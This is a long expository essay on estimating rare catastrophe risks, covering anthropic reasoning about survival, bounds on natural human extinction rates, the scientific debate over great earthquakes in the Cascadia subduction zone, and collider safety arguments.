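The reply depends on treating survival as evidence. Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to answer the objection that nobody can observe their own non-existence, so existing should never change anyone's credences. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. Someone who plans to keep the same gun for a second round has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while someone who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, the player would have no reason to keep it.

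Thomas also needs two more specific assumptions. One is that Jack, knowing all the facts about both planets, should find "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" equally probable whatever the value of P. Otherwise, learning which of them he is could change his estimate. Some philosophers reject this kind of assumption.

The other is that people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. This can conflict with reasoning that starts before Jacob knows who he is. He has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in a world of 10 people, but only 1 in 100 in a world of 100, so learning that he is Jacob would be evidence for the smaller world. Such reasoning leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that early extinction is more likely than it otherwise seems. Some philosophers avoid that result with the self-indication assumption,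 which treats one's own existence as evidence for worlds with more people. Thomas prefers to keep the rule about chances and not to worry about what someone with no idea who they are should believe.

The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, on which people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their world. Jessica Taylor argues in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* that this assumption doesn't produce an anthropic shadow either. Suppose a planet's first generation faces either a 50% or a 10% chance of extinction, each equally likely, and that if it survives, the second generation will be the last. On either assumption, someone in the second generation should lower their credence in the 50% risk from 50% to 36%. They would reach the same figure after seeing a dry day if the chance of rain had been either 50% or 10%, with each equally likely.

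Crisford found one set of assumptions under which the anthropic shadow holds. There must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and each observer must reason as if picked at random only from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some planets would then reach that stage whatever the rate of catastrophe, so reaching it would be no evidence about the rate. But Crisford could find no good reason to restrict the group of observers in this way, and with a broader group, survival is again evidence about the rate.

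Philosophers still disagree about whether existence counts as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) asks whether the existence of life supports theories on which many histories are real. It accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this doesn't explain why there is any world with life. That supports Thomas's starting point, though the paper acknowledges that its argument depends on that starting point.

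For a single planet, Thomas's case seems stronger, because the alternative leads to such bad decisions in Russian roulette. Thomas's argument also raises the lower limit on the average time between vacuum decay events. Thomas calculates that this time is probably at least 4.5 billion years if our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, compared with a limit of 2.5 billion years based on Earth's formation date.

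### A limit from 200,000 years of human survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply the same formula to our own species. They take *Homo sapiens* to be at least 200,000 years old and assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving this long is exp(−200,000μ). They then ask which rates would make that survival very improbable:

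exp(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶, so μ = 13.8/200,000 = 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 14,000

exp(−200,000μ) = 10⁻¹, so μ = 2.30/200,000 = 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 87,000

At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had one chance in a million of lasting this long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that and likely below 1 in 87,000, a rate that would have given humans one chance in ten. As with the rule of three, turning these figures into credences about the rate requires a prior. Someone who began by considering a negligible risk and a risk of 1 in 87,000 equally likely would end with a credence of about 9% in the higher one.

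A longer record gives a tighter limit. Starting from a 315,000-year-old fossil found in Morocco lowers the "likely" limit to about 1 in 137,000. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000, provided those earlier humans faced a similar risk.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" also tests whether the need for observers could have distorted its result. A species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science before it can study its own past. In one model, this transition has the same chance of happening every year. However small that chance is, the paper's upper limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction rise only to about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 53,000. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that became scientific would have done so unusually fast, so they would look back on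 a history much shorter than our 200,000 years.

Two other models, in which the transition becomes more likely over time or takes several steps, usually gave similar results. The limits failed badly only when early science was almost impossible. In the extreme case, a species needs a fixed 200,000 years to become scientific, so every species that does has a history at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

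Thomas thinks that even the fixed-time model needs no correction. The adjusted calculation assumes that humans survived long enough to become scientific, so it leaves out the evidence that this survival provides. If people learned that science takes 200,000 years to develop, they would also learn that their ancestors had survived that long. Including this evidence restores the original limits.

Other species provide a check that depends less on our own survival. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, well below both limits. Most of the hazards they list are also rare enough to fit these limits. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across, for example, hit Earth about every 6 million years. By one estimate, supervolcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which would exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit if each one killed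 everybody. But people in South Africa survived the huge Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population collapse then.

### Why the limit covers only natural causes

The calculation assumes that past humans faced at least as much risk as people do now. That is reasonable for asteroids, but nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI were absent for more than 99.9% of the 200,000 years, so the record provides almost no evidence about the risks they pose. If a technology introduced ten years ago carried a 1% chance of human extinction every year, humanity would have had about a 90% chance of surviving until today.

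Even if we accept the anthropic shadow, it applies only to wars that kill everyone, so the Cold War's peaceful end is still evidence about the risk of nuclear war. People sometimes argue that it is no evidence, because nobody would be here if the Cold War had gone badly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end humanity. With Q at 0.999, the correction in the toy model is less than 0.1%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore ordinary frequency evidence, but the record is short. With about 80 years of data, the rule of three excludes only rates above roughly 4% a year.

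Man-made risks could far exceed the limit of 1 in 14,000 for the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If it was one in three, and a nuclear war had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the natural limit. Both inputs are judgements rather than estimates based on a count of past wars.

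Some hazards are partly natural. A new disease might once have killed off a single isolated group, but modern travel could carry it around the world. The limit is still of some use here. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times greater, or 870 times if the record of the whole genus is the right guide.

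## Inference from mechanism and from similar cases

In 1984 Heaton and Kanamori had no record of a great earthquake in the Cascadia subduction zone, so they compared it with zones that had produced them. Seismologists call a subduction zone strongly coupled if nearly all its movement comes in earthquakes, and weakly coupled if its plates mostly creep past each other. If the two kinds also differ in ways that geologists can observe at any time, they can classify a zone without waiting for an earthquake.

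### The comparison of 1984

The main evidence was a correlation that Larry Ruff and Kanamori published in 1980. They took the largest earthquake on record in each major subduction zone and related its magnitude to the age of the sinking plate and the speed at which the two plates converge. The 1984 paper, which Shearer reprints, gives the formula as:

M = 7.96 − 0.00889T + 0.134V

Here T is the plate's age in millions of years and V is the speed in centimetres a year. The recorded magnitudes had a standard deviation of 0.4 around the formula's values. The physical explanation was buoyancy. A plate is hot when it forms at a mid-ocean ridge and grows colder and denser with age, so a young plate resists sinking and presses harder against the plate above it.

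The plate sinking beneath Cascadia is 10 to 15 million years old, and Heaton and Kanamori put its speed at 3 to 4 centimetres a year. With the midpoints of those ranges, the formula gives a magnitude of 7.96 − 0.11 + 0.47, or 8.3, to which they attached an error of plus or minus 0.5. The speed was unremarkable, but in their comparison, every zone whose plate was younger than 40 million years was strongly coupled. The studies behind the correlation had left out Cascadia, so the result was a prediction for a zone that had not been used to fit the formula.

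Cascadia resembled strongly coupled zones in other ways. Its trench is shallow, the plate slopes down gently at 10 to 15 degrees, and the sea floor entering the zone is smooth. It has no active back-arc basin, which is sea floor that opens behind the volcanoes where the upper plate is pulling apart. These resemblances are not entirely independent evidence, because a young, buoyant plate tends to produce both a shallow trench and a gentle slope.

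Heaton and Kanamori also argued that the zone's lack of small earthquakes was a warning sign. Weakly coupled zones have no great earthquakes but plenty of small ones. On the San Andreas fault in California, the creeping middle section produces many small earthquakes, while the sections that broke in 1857 and 1906 now produce almost none. If Cascadia was creeping without even small earthquakes, it would be the only subduction zone known to do so. They concluded only that the evidence justified further study of a possible great earthquake.

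### The case for harmless sliding

The quiet on the plate boundary was hard to explain on either view, and it made Cascadia an unusual member of either class. At the 1987 council meeting, Robert Crosson described about 5,000 earthquakes in the region, all of them inside one plate or the other, with none of any appreciable size on the boundary between them. At the same meeting, Heaton acknowledged that zones with magnitude 8 earthquakes usually have fairly high rates of smaller ones too, and he questioned how useful the San Andreas was as a guide to subduction zones.

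Charles Sammis, of the University of Southern California, offered a physical reason why the plates might slide harmlessly. When two rock surfaces slip, friction between them can fall or rise as they speed up. If friction falls, a small slip can accelerate into an earthquake, after which the surfaces stick again. If friction rises, the slip slows and the rocks creep. Heat favors creep, and Sammis thought the Juan de Fuca plate was unusually hot. The plate is young, and a thick layer of sediment covers it all the way to the ridge where it forms. The sediment stops seawater from circulating through the crust and carrying heat away.

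One factor, however, favored earthquakes. The rock around a fault acts like a spring, and if it is soft enough, it keeps pushing after the slip begins. Sammis concluded that it was not obvious that stable sliding could occur. James Dieterich added that the laboratory data needed to settle the stiffness question were missing or contradictory.

Both sides reasoned from the plate's youth. Heaton and Kanamori expected a young plate to be buoyant and therefore to stick, while Sammis expected it to be hot and therefore perhaps to slide. Both effects are physically reasonable, and neither side showed which was stronger in Cascadia. Sammis's point about sediment also weakened the comparison with other zones, because few of them had both a plate that young and sediment that thick.

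### Two readings of the strain

Measurements of the land gave more direct evidence of whether the fault was locked. J. C. Savage and colleagues had found the shortening near Seattle in surveys made between 1971 and 1979, and they attributed it to a locked fault offshore. If they were right, land elsewhere along the coast should be shortening in the same direction. They tested this at several sites on the Olympic Peninsula and Vancouver Island, and at each one the greatest compression ran east-northeast, at around 0.1 millimetres per kilometre each year.

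The model by Savage and his colleagues also explained the slow rise of the coast, about 2 millimetres a year, which Masataka Ando and Emery Balazs had taken as a sign of creep in 1979. In the model, a locked fault bends the upper plate, which lifts the coast and squeezes the land as far inland as Puget Sound. The rise was therefore compatible with both a locked and a creeping fault, and only the squeezing helped to distinguish them.

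Even the squeezing was ambiguous, because it might be the permanent deformation that Dieterich mentioned rather than elastic strain that an earthquake would release. Savage and his colleague Michael Lisowski thought the strain was much too large to be permanent deformation around a creeping fault, where the plates should hardly deform. For comparison, they used the Shumagin Islands in Alaska, where they had found no significant strain and which they tentatively believed to lie above a creeping section of fault.

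They acknowledged that the land could have been stretching toward the north-northwest instead of shortening toward the east-northeast, because their surveys showed how strain differed between directions but not its absolute size. They also acknowledged that a "silent" earthquake, a slip too slow to shake the ground, could release the strain. Wayne Thatcher, a member of the council, noted that the coupling could be complete or only a tenth of that. At 4 centimetres a year, a fully locked fault stores 8 metres of slip in 200 years, while one with a tenth of the coupling stores 80 centimetres.

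Silent slip does occur in Cascadia. Instruments recorded an episode in 2012, but it was on a deeper part of the fault and did not relieve the stress on the locked part above. Heaton and Kanamori were right that the zone could produce great earthquakes, as the earthquake of 1700 shows, but their formula was less accurate about the size. That earthquake's estimated magnitude, 8.7 to 9.2, is mostly above their range of 7.8 to 8.8. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 11 times the energy of an 8.3, the midpoint of their range.

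### Where the correlation failed

On 26 December 2004 a giant earthquake ruptured the plate boundary off Sumatra and the Andaman Islands. Stein and Okal (2007), in *Ultralong Period Seismic Study of the December 2004 Indian Ocean Earthquake*, put its magnitude at 9.3, based on how the whole Earth vibrated afterwards. Caltech noted that the oceanic crust there is old and dense and that the plates converge slowly, the opposite of the conditions seismologists expected for giant earthquakes. Part of the rupture even ran beside an active back-arc basin. In 2011 the boundary of another old plate ruptured off the Tohoku region of northeast Japan, in the earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident.

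The 1980 formula gives the following values for the three zones, using present estimates of age and speed for the two that surprised people:

| Zone | Plate age (million years) | Speed (cm a year) | Magnitude from the formula | Largest known earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascadia | 12.5 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 8.7–9.2 (1700) |
| Sumatra–Andaman | 73 | 5 | 8.0 | 9.1–9.3 (2004) |
| Northeast Japan | 130 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9.0 (2011) |

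The formula's errors for Sumatra and Japan are more than one unit of magnitude, or nearly three of its standard deviations. Yet both zones had seemed to fit the formula in 1984, when the largest earthquakes in the comparison were magnitude 7.9 for Sumatra and 8.2 for northeast Japan.

Ruff and Kanamori wanted to explain the largest earthquake each subduction zone could produce, but they could use only the largest one on record. A century of records will usually miss an earthquake that comes every 1,000 years. Strain builds up sooner where plates move fast, so those zones would tend to have larger earthquakes on record even if slow zones could produce earthquakes just as large. Comparing Cascadia with other zones was supposed to make up for its short record, but the other zones had short records too.

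Goldfinger, Ikeda and colleagues, in *Superquakes and Supercycles*, report that nobody had thought either Sumatra or Tohoku could produce an earthquake much larger than magnitude 8.4. A later theory held that thick sediment smooths the boundary between the plates and lets a rupture spread farther. The paper points out that Tohoku contradicts this theory too, because the sea floor entering the Japan Trench carries little sediment. Goldfinger and colleagues regard most earlier estimates of the largest possible earthquake at subduction zones as suspect.

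A different mechanistic argument did better in Japan. Surveys over about 100 years showed northeast Japan shortening by several tens of millimetres a year, but its folds and faults recorded only 5 to 7 millimetres a year over geological time. Most of the modern shortening therefore had to be elastic, and something had to release it. The past century's earthquakes, of magnitude 7 to 8.4, had not done so. Yasutaka Ikeda inferred in 2003 and 2005 that larger slips must occur at much longer intervals. His reasoning is close to Savage's in Cascadia, and it depends on the strain stored on the fault itself rather than on the fault's resemblance to others.

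### Whether any subduction zone can reach magnitude 9

Robert McCaffrey argued in 2008 that nobody could rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake in any long subduction zone, because the records were so short. Length matters because magnitude depends on the area of fault that breaks and how far it slips, and a short zone has too little fault for an earthquake that large. Brizzi et al. (2018) still treated it as an open question whether a long zone needs only enough time to produce a giant earthquake or also needs special conditions.

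In *Where giant earthquakes may come*, Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues disputed the related view that all subduction zones follow the same statistical law. They defined a giant earthquake as one of magnitude 8.5 or more and collected data on 3,283 earthquakes of various sizes at plate boundaries between 1976 and 2007. Of 62 zones, 34 had enough data to fit a separate Gutenberg-Richter line, and the slopes ranged from about 0.6 to 1.9. To test whether chance could explain that spread, they simulated 10,000 sets of catalogues in which every zone had the same underlying slope. The slopes estimated from the simulated data almost never varied as much.

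Extending each line to magnitude 8.5 gave yearly rates that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Northern Chile's rate is about one giant earthquake every 60 years, and the Marianas' is about one every 55,000 years. The extrapolations are so long that, for the zone with the steepest line, south of Japan, an error of one standard deviation in the slope changes the rate roughly tenfold. But Marzocchi and colleagues checked the rates against giant earthquakes before 1976 and after 2007, which they had not used to estimate the rates, and found that these had struck mainly in the zones with high rates.

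This does not refute McCaffrey, because the lines have no upper limit and so allow a giant earthquake anywhere. But they do cast doubt on treating all zones as about equally dangerous just because any of them could produce one. The method can't be applied to Cascadia, because it requires at least 20 moderate earthquakes on the plate boundary. Strain measurements are more useful for quiet faults. *A Global Set of Subduction Zone Earthquake Scenarios and Recurrence* uses this approach to estimate the size of possible earthquakes from the coupling at 15 subduction zones and along the Himalaya.

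### Allowing for a flawed argument

Anyone who relied on the 1980 correlation needed to consider both the earthquakes it predicted and the chance that it was wrong. The formula from Ord and colleagues includes both. In it, the probability of the catastrophe, P(X), is the risk if the argument is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by how likely that case is.

Suppose an engineer in 2000 uses the correlation to put the chance of a magnitude 9 earthquake off northeast Japan in the next 50 years at 1 in 10,000. She allows a 20% chance that the correlation is worthless. In that case she would expect such an earthquake about every 1,000 years, which gives a 5% chance in 50 years. With these invented numbers:

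P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0101

Her estimate rises about a hundredfold, to 1%, and nearly all of that 1% comes from the second term. Making the correlation more precise would hardly change the estimate. She would do better to find out how often giant earthquakes happen if the correlation fails.

To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a lithium-7 reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are more common than one might expect. In a sample of papers from *Nature*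 and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, an unknown error in an argument could just as easily mean that a risk is lower than estimated as higher. But when the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. They also address the objection that this reasoning would make even dropping a pencil dangerous, since no proof of its safety is infallible. They answer that without a plausible mechanism, disaster is about as likely to follow from *not* dropping the pencil, so the two risks cancel.

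### The collider safety case

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists considered whether its collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a clump of hypothetical strange matter that would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) lists five things that would all have to be true: strange matter is stable, some clumps of it have a negative charge, the collider can make them, they survive being slowed down, and they then grow without stopping. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing.

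They also argued from similar cases. Cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. A CERN panel reasoned that if such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The panel calculated from this that the chance of catastrophe in ten years of running the collider was below 2 in 100 million.

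Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in that case was 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Taking the panel's upper bound as the risk if its argument is sound:

P(X) = 0.00000002 × 0.997 + 0.0001 × 0.003 ≈ 0.00000032

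That is 16 times the published bound. The result depends on the invented figure of 1 in 10,000, and someone who trusts the theoretical arguments could reasonably choose a far smaller number. If that number is below about 1 in 150,000, the chance of error adds less to the total than the published bound does.

Kent's criticism applies even if the panel made no mistakes. A bound is the largest risk that the evidence does not rule out, and the true risk may be zero. But Kent argues that if the bound alone is supposed to be reassuring enough, people should be willing to go ahead with a risk that large. Two in 100 million, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, is 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers.

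The panel had also said that its bound made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. That period contains 50 million ten-year runs, so if the risk equals the bound, the expected number of catastrophes is one, and the chance of destroying the Earth in that time is 63%. A separate review for Brookhaven, based on the Moon's survival, described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

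The Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. The bounds in the Brookhaven review correspond to one expected killer strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving. By the rule of three, excluding a rate with 95% confidence requires three expected strangelets, which would make each bound three times as high.

Kent also found that the bounds depended on theory. To compare cosmic-ray collisions with those in a collider, physicists have to assume which collisions make strangelets, how fast the strangelets move and how stable they are. The bounds are therefore at best partly independent of the theoretical arguments, and both may fail if the theory of strange matter is badly wrong.

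In a later study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments to address a different fear, that the machine would make a dangerous black hole. They argued first that any such black hole should evaporate at once. If black holes didn't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth or stars, which have survived. And if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one alone, though they still wanted more work on the chance of a shared error. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A one in 1,000 chance of a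 mistake common to all three would raise that to about one in 1,000.

### Judging a mechanistic argument

A useful mechanism rules out some possible outcomes. If plates converge at 4 centimetres a year, a fault that slips 20 metres in each great earthquake cannot have one more often than every 500 years on average. The surveys on Vancouver Island could also have contradicted Savage's explanation, by finding no compression or compression in another direction. McCaffrey's proposal rules out much less. A century without a giant earthquake in the Marianas is no evidence against it, so although it is a sensible warning against complacency, it gives little help in deciding where to build sea walls.

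An argument is also more credible if it has worked on cases that were not used to build it. The 1980 correlation fitted its original data and held in Cascadia, but then failed twice in seven years. Marzocchi and colleagues' rates have passed one such test. For probabilities too small to observe directly, Ord and colleagues suggest testing whether the same model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. Researchers can likewise test a theory of how AI systems might cause a catastrophe only on lesser kinds of misbehaviour, and success there may not carry over to catastrophes.

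Finally, one has to ask how many other mechanisms fit the same facts, since a likelihood ratio depends on the rival hypothesis as much as on the favored one. Thick sediment was a reason to expect creep in Sammis's account but giant ruptures in the later theory. Until someone could show which effect was larger, it was hardly evidence for either. The strain near Seattle was better evidence, but silent earthquakes could still have been releasing it. Cascadia's geologists needed an observation that would be hard to explain under the rival hypotheses, such as signs that long stretches of coast had dropped suddenly and that the sea had rushed in at the same time.

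## Physical traces of unrecorded events

The geologist Brian Atwater found such signs in the tidal mud of Washington's outer coast. In a 1987 paper, which Shearer reprints, he described coastal lowlands that had dropped to within reach of the tides at least six times in the past 7,000 years. Sheets of sand covered at least three of these buried lowlands. Nobody had looked for buried lowlands in the Pacific Northwest before. This work is part of paleoseismology, the study of past earthquakes through the marks they left in soil, sediment and landforms.

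### How an earthquake marks a coast

Between earthquakes, a locked fault slowly bends the upper plate and lifts the coast. When the fault slips, the edge of that plate lurches toward the sea, the rock behind it stretches, and the coast drops. Atwater estimated that the coast of Washington dropped 0.5 to 2 metres each time. High tides can then cover a marsh or forest that used to stand just above them. The slip usually also sets off a tsunami, which can spread sand over the sunken ground. The tides then bring in mud, which buries the sand and the soil, while salt water kills the trees. Eventually the mud builds up high enough for marsh plants to return and form a new soil above the old one.

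People watched tidal silt bury land in Alaska after the great earthquake of 1964. The earthquake lowered the land around Portage, near Anchorage, by 1.6 metres, and the loose ground settled by another 0.8 metres. The tides then spread silt over 18 square kilometres and killed a forest at least 250 years old. By 1973 the silt was about 1.5 metres thick on the seaward side of the highway. Older silt of the same kind lay under the buried soil, so the same thing may have happened there before.

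When sea level rises slowly, by contrast, the marsh builds up at the same rate and leaves one continuous bed of peat, which can be many metres thick. Puget Sound has peat of this kind. Personius and Nelson (2006), in *Fault number 781, Cascadia megathrust*, describe nearly 4 metres of similar peat beneath the marshes of the Siuslaw River in Oregon, with gradual boundaries between peat and mud.

On Washington's outer coast, Atwater found peaty soils 5 to 20 centimetres thick, separated by 0.5 to 1 metre of mud. Each soil ended abruptly at the top. The mud just above it contained the underground stems of seaside arrowgrass, which at Willapa Bay dominates only on ground at least half a metre lower than the high marsh. So the land had dropped at least half a metre, too quickly for the marsh to keep up. Higher up, the mud changed gradually back to marsh soil.

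Storms and floods don't explain the buried soils, because they raise a marsh's surface by adding sediment. Atwater also considered whether shaking had merely compacted soft ground, as at Portage, but the mud covered the soils even at the edges of the valley, where they lay on stiff, much older deposits.

One sheet of sand at Willapa Bay was up to 7 centimetres thick and ran 3 kilometres up a valley, becoming thinner and finer inland, so the water had come from the bay. A great storm or a tsunami from the far side of the Pacific could have left such a sheet, but it would have been a coincidence for either to arrive just when the land sank. Almost all the sand lay directly on the buried soils. If years had passed between the sinking and the wave, mud should have separated the soil from the sand.

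Drowned trees make the timing much more precise. Along the Columbia River, researchers studied rings in the roots of dead cedars that had grown in the youngest buried soil and found that the trees died between August 1699 and May 1700. The trees in the "ghost forest" at Copalis, Washington, died the same winter. A slow rise of the sea would kill a coastal forest gradually, starting with the lowest trees. A storm might kill many trees at once, but it would leave the ground at its old height.

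Sudden drops also explained why short-term and long-term measurements of the coast's rise disagreed. Tide gauges and survey marks showed the coast rising by 2 to 3 millimetres a year over about 50 years, but old marine terraces showed an average rise of less than 0.5 millimetres a year over 100,000 years. Both can be right if the coast gains an extra 2 millimetres a year for 500 years and then drops by a metre.

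### The first dates

Living plants take in radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so the amount left in a buried root shows roughly when the plant died. At the council meeting in April 1987, Atwater gave radiocarbon dates for four sudden drops in land level in southwestern Washington: about 300, 1,700, 2,700 and 3,000 to 3,400 years ago.

The youngest drop had dates from two places 60 kilometres apart, the Niawiakum and Copalis rivers, while the others had dates only from the Niawiakum. Farther north, near Neah Bay, the latest drop seemed to be about 1,100 years old and had no counterpart at Willapa Bay. Atwater said more work was needed to show how far each drop had extended and whether these four were the only great earthquakes in that period.

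His four dates probably were not a complete record. The three intervals between them average nearly 1,000 years, while the later count of seven great earthquakes in 3,500 years gives an average of about 500. An incomplete set of traces makes a hazard look rarer than it is, just as an incomplete written record does.

### What the council made of the mud

Atwater took five council members to see the buried soils the day before the presentations. John Davies, Alaska's state seismologist, came back largely persuaded. He thought earthquakes were the easiest explanation and that anyone who disagreed now had to account for the layers. He suggested an interval of 500 to 800 years between earthquakes, though he still wanted answers to Sammis's questions about heat and friction. William Ellsworth also thought great earthquakes were the most likely explanation, with an interval of about 1,000 years,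 but he noted that interpretation of the layers had only begun.

Kanamori called the evidence for large past earthquakes very good but remained undecided. He could not explain why the region had gone 50 years without an earthquake above magnitude 6 or 6.5, and he did not know what to make of such a young plate under such thick sediment.

John Filson, the vice chairman, accepted that strain was building up but still doubted that an earthquake had to release it. He also asked why the coast had no raised terraces from the past 10,000 years, since great earthquakes lift the shore in some other subduction zones. Atwater answered that this part of the coast sinks in an earthquake. Selwyn Sacks, another member, suggested that the land might have moved over a period of years, which would not require an earthquake.

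Sykes was evenly split and thought a magnitude 9 earthquake was a remote possibility. He wanted far more work on the recent geology of the coast and a better idea of which part of the fault was locked. Wayne Thatcher considered Atwater's data critical to every argument on the subject and wanted other experienced people to study them. He expected a series of earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 rather than a single giant one.

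Davies and Ellsworth had gone on the field trip, while Kanamori, Filson, Sacks and Sykes had not. Seeing the layers may have been more convincing than hearing about them, or the members who went may already have been interested.

Much of the disagreement was about how easily something other than an earthquake could produce the same layers. Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 20% chance that great earthquakes occurred and, if they did, a 50% chance of finding layers like Atwater's. If she thinks other processes would produce such layers only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 50 and her credence rises to 93%. If she puts that figure at 10%, the ratio is 5 and her credence rises only to 56%. These numbers are invented, but they show how Davies and Sykes could hear the same evidence and reach such different conclusions.

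Sykes wrote to the director of the U.S. Geological Survey that a large earthquake should be "taken seriously although the evidence is not yet compelling". That was a fair judgement at the time, because Atwater himself estimated that an earthquake of magnitude 8 should break at least 100 kilometres of fault, and he had matching dates over only 60 kilometres.

Atwater's paper also proposed two tests of his explanation. If it was right, soils buried in the same earthquake should be the same age for more than 100 kilometres along the coast, and shaking should have forced liquefied sand up through the ground when the land sank. Later work supported both predictions. Walton, Staisch and colleagues report in *Toward an integrative geological and geophysical view of Cascadia subduction zone earthquakes* that wetlands along more than 1,000 kilometres of the subduction zone contain an abrupt boundary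 between soil and mud that dates from 1700. On islands in the lower Columbia River, Atwater found sand that had been forced upward about 300 years ago.

The size of the earthquake was harder to infer from the ground. Personius and Nelson report that one team compared the sand intrusions with those from other earthquakes and concluded that the last Cascadia earthquake was probably no larger than magnitude 8. But the riverbanks have retreated by 100 to 600 metres since the 1870s, so the most strongly shaken ground may be gone. The higher estimate of 8.7 to 9.2 relies partly on models of the tsunami that reached Japan.

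### Layers on the sea floor

Strong shaking can also set off landslides underwater. The loosened sediment mixes with water and runs downhill as a dense current, often through a submarine canyon. As the current slows, the sediment settles into a layer called a turbidite, which has a sharp base and becomes finer toward the top because coarse grains sink first. Between these events, ordinary mud settles slowly on the sea floor.

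As early as 1987, LaVerne Kulm told the council that turbidites off Oregon and Washington recurred about every 400 years, but said there was no basis for treating that as the interval between earthquakes. Filson suggested that sediment might pile up until it slid, without any shaking.

John Adams, of the Geological Survey of Canada, answered this objection in 1990 with what geologists call the confluence test. Gary Griggs had collected cores from several sea-floor channels, and according to the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network they all contained 13 turbidites above the ash from the eruption of Mount Mazama, about 7,600 years ago. Some of these channels join farther down. If sediment had come down the branches at different times, the channel below the junction should contain more layers than either branch, but it also contained 13. Adams concluded that the currents had come down the branches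 together, as they would if one earthquake had shaken all of them.

Cores from sites farther apart extended the count to 19 sandy turbidites in about 10,000 years, an average interval of 500 to 530 years. Buried soils in southern Washington and northernmost Oregon give an average of 500 to 540 years over the past 5,000 years. The soils record sinking land and the turbidites record sliding sediment, so their agreement is better evidence than a longer series of either would be.

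### Doubts about matching the layers

Atwater and Griggs, whose fieldwork had supplied much of the evidence, were among those who later questioned the turbidite record. According to Walton and colleagues, critics doubt that geologists know the routes sediment took through the channels well enough for the confluence test to be infallible. Goldfinger and colleagues replied that many kinds of sites, including some unconnected ones, have consistent sequences of layers.

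Matching layers between distant sites is difficult because radiocarbon dates are typically uncertain by a few hundred years. Suppose two sites have turbidites every 500 years on average, at unrelated times, and a geologist matches any two whose dates are within 150 years of each other. About 45% of the layers at one site would have a match at the other by luck. With an average interval of 240 years, the figure is 71%. All 19 layers in a sequence would almost never match by luck, so the overall pattern is much more secure than any single match. This assumes the geologist did not choose which layers to compare after seeing the dates.

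Geologists also use a layer's thickness and texture as a fingerprint. Hill, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread abyssal turbidites record megathrust earthquake-triggered landslides and coseismic deformation*, point out that this assumes a consistent relationship between how a fault ruptures and the layer that results. The assumption was hard to check because few studies had traced a turbidite to the landslide that produced it.

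Hill and colleagues traced some turbidites to landslides off Crescent City, in northern California. No canyon there carries sediment down from the continental shelf, so sediment moved by storms and floods is unlikely to reach the deep sea floor. An underwater robot mapped the bottom in enough detail to show a landslide scar 10 metres high and 4 kilometres long near the foot of the slope. Below the slope, the team found at least five buried masses of debris, which grew thinner farther out to sea and turned into turbidites.

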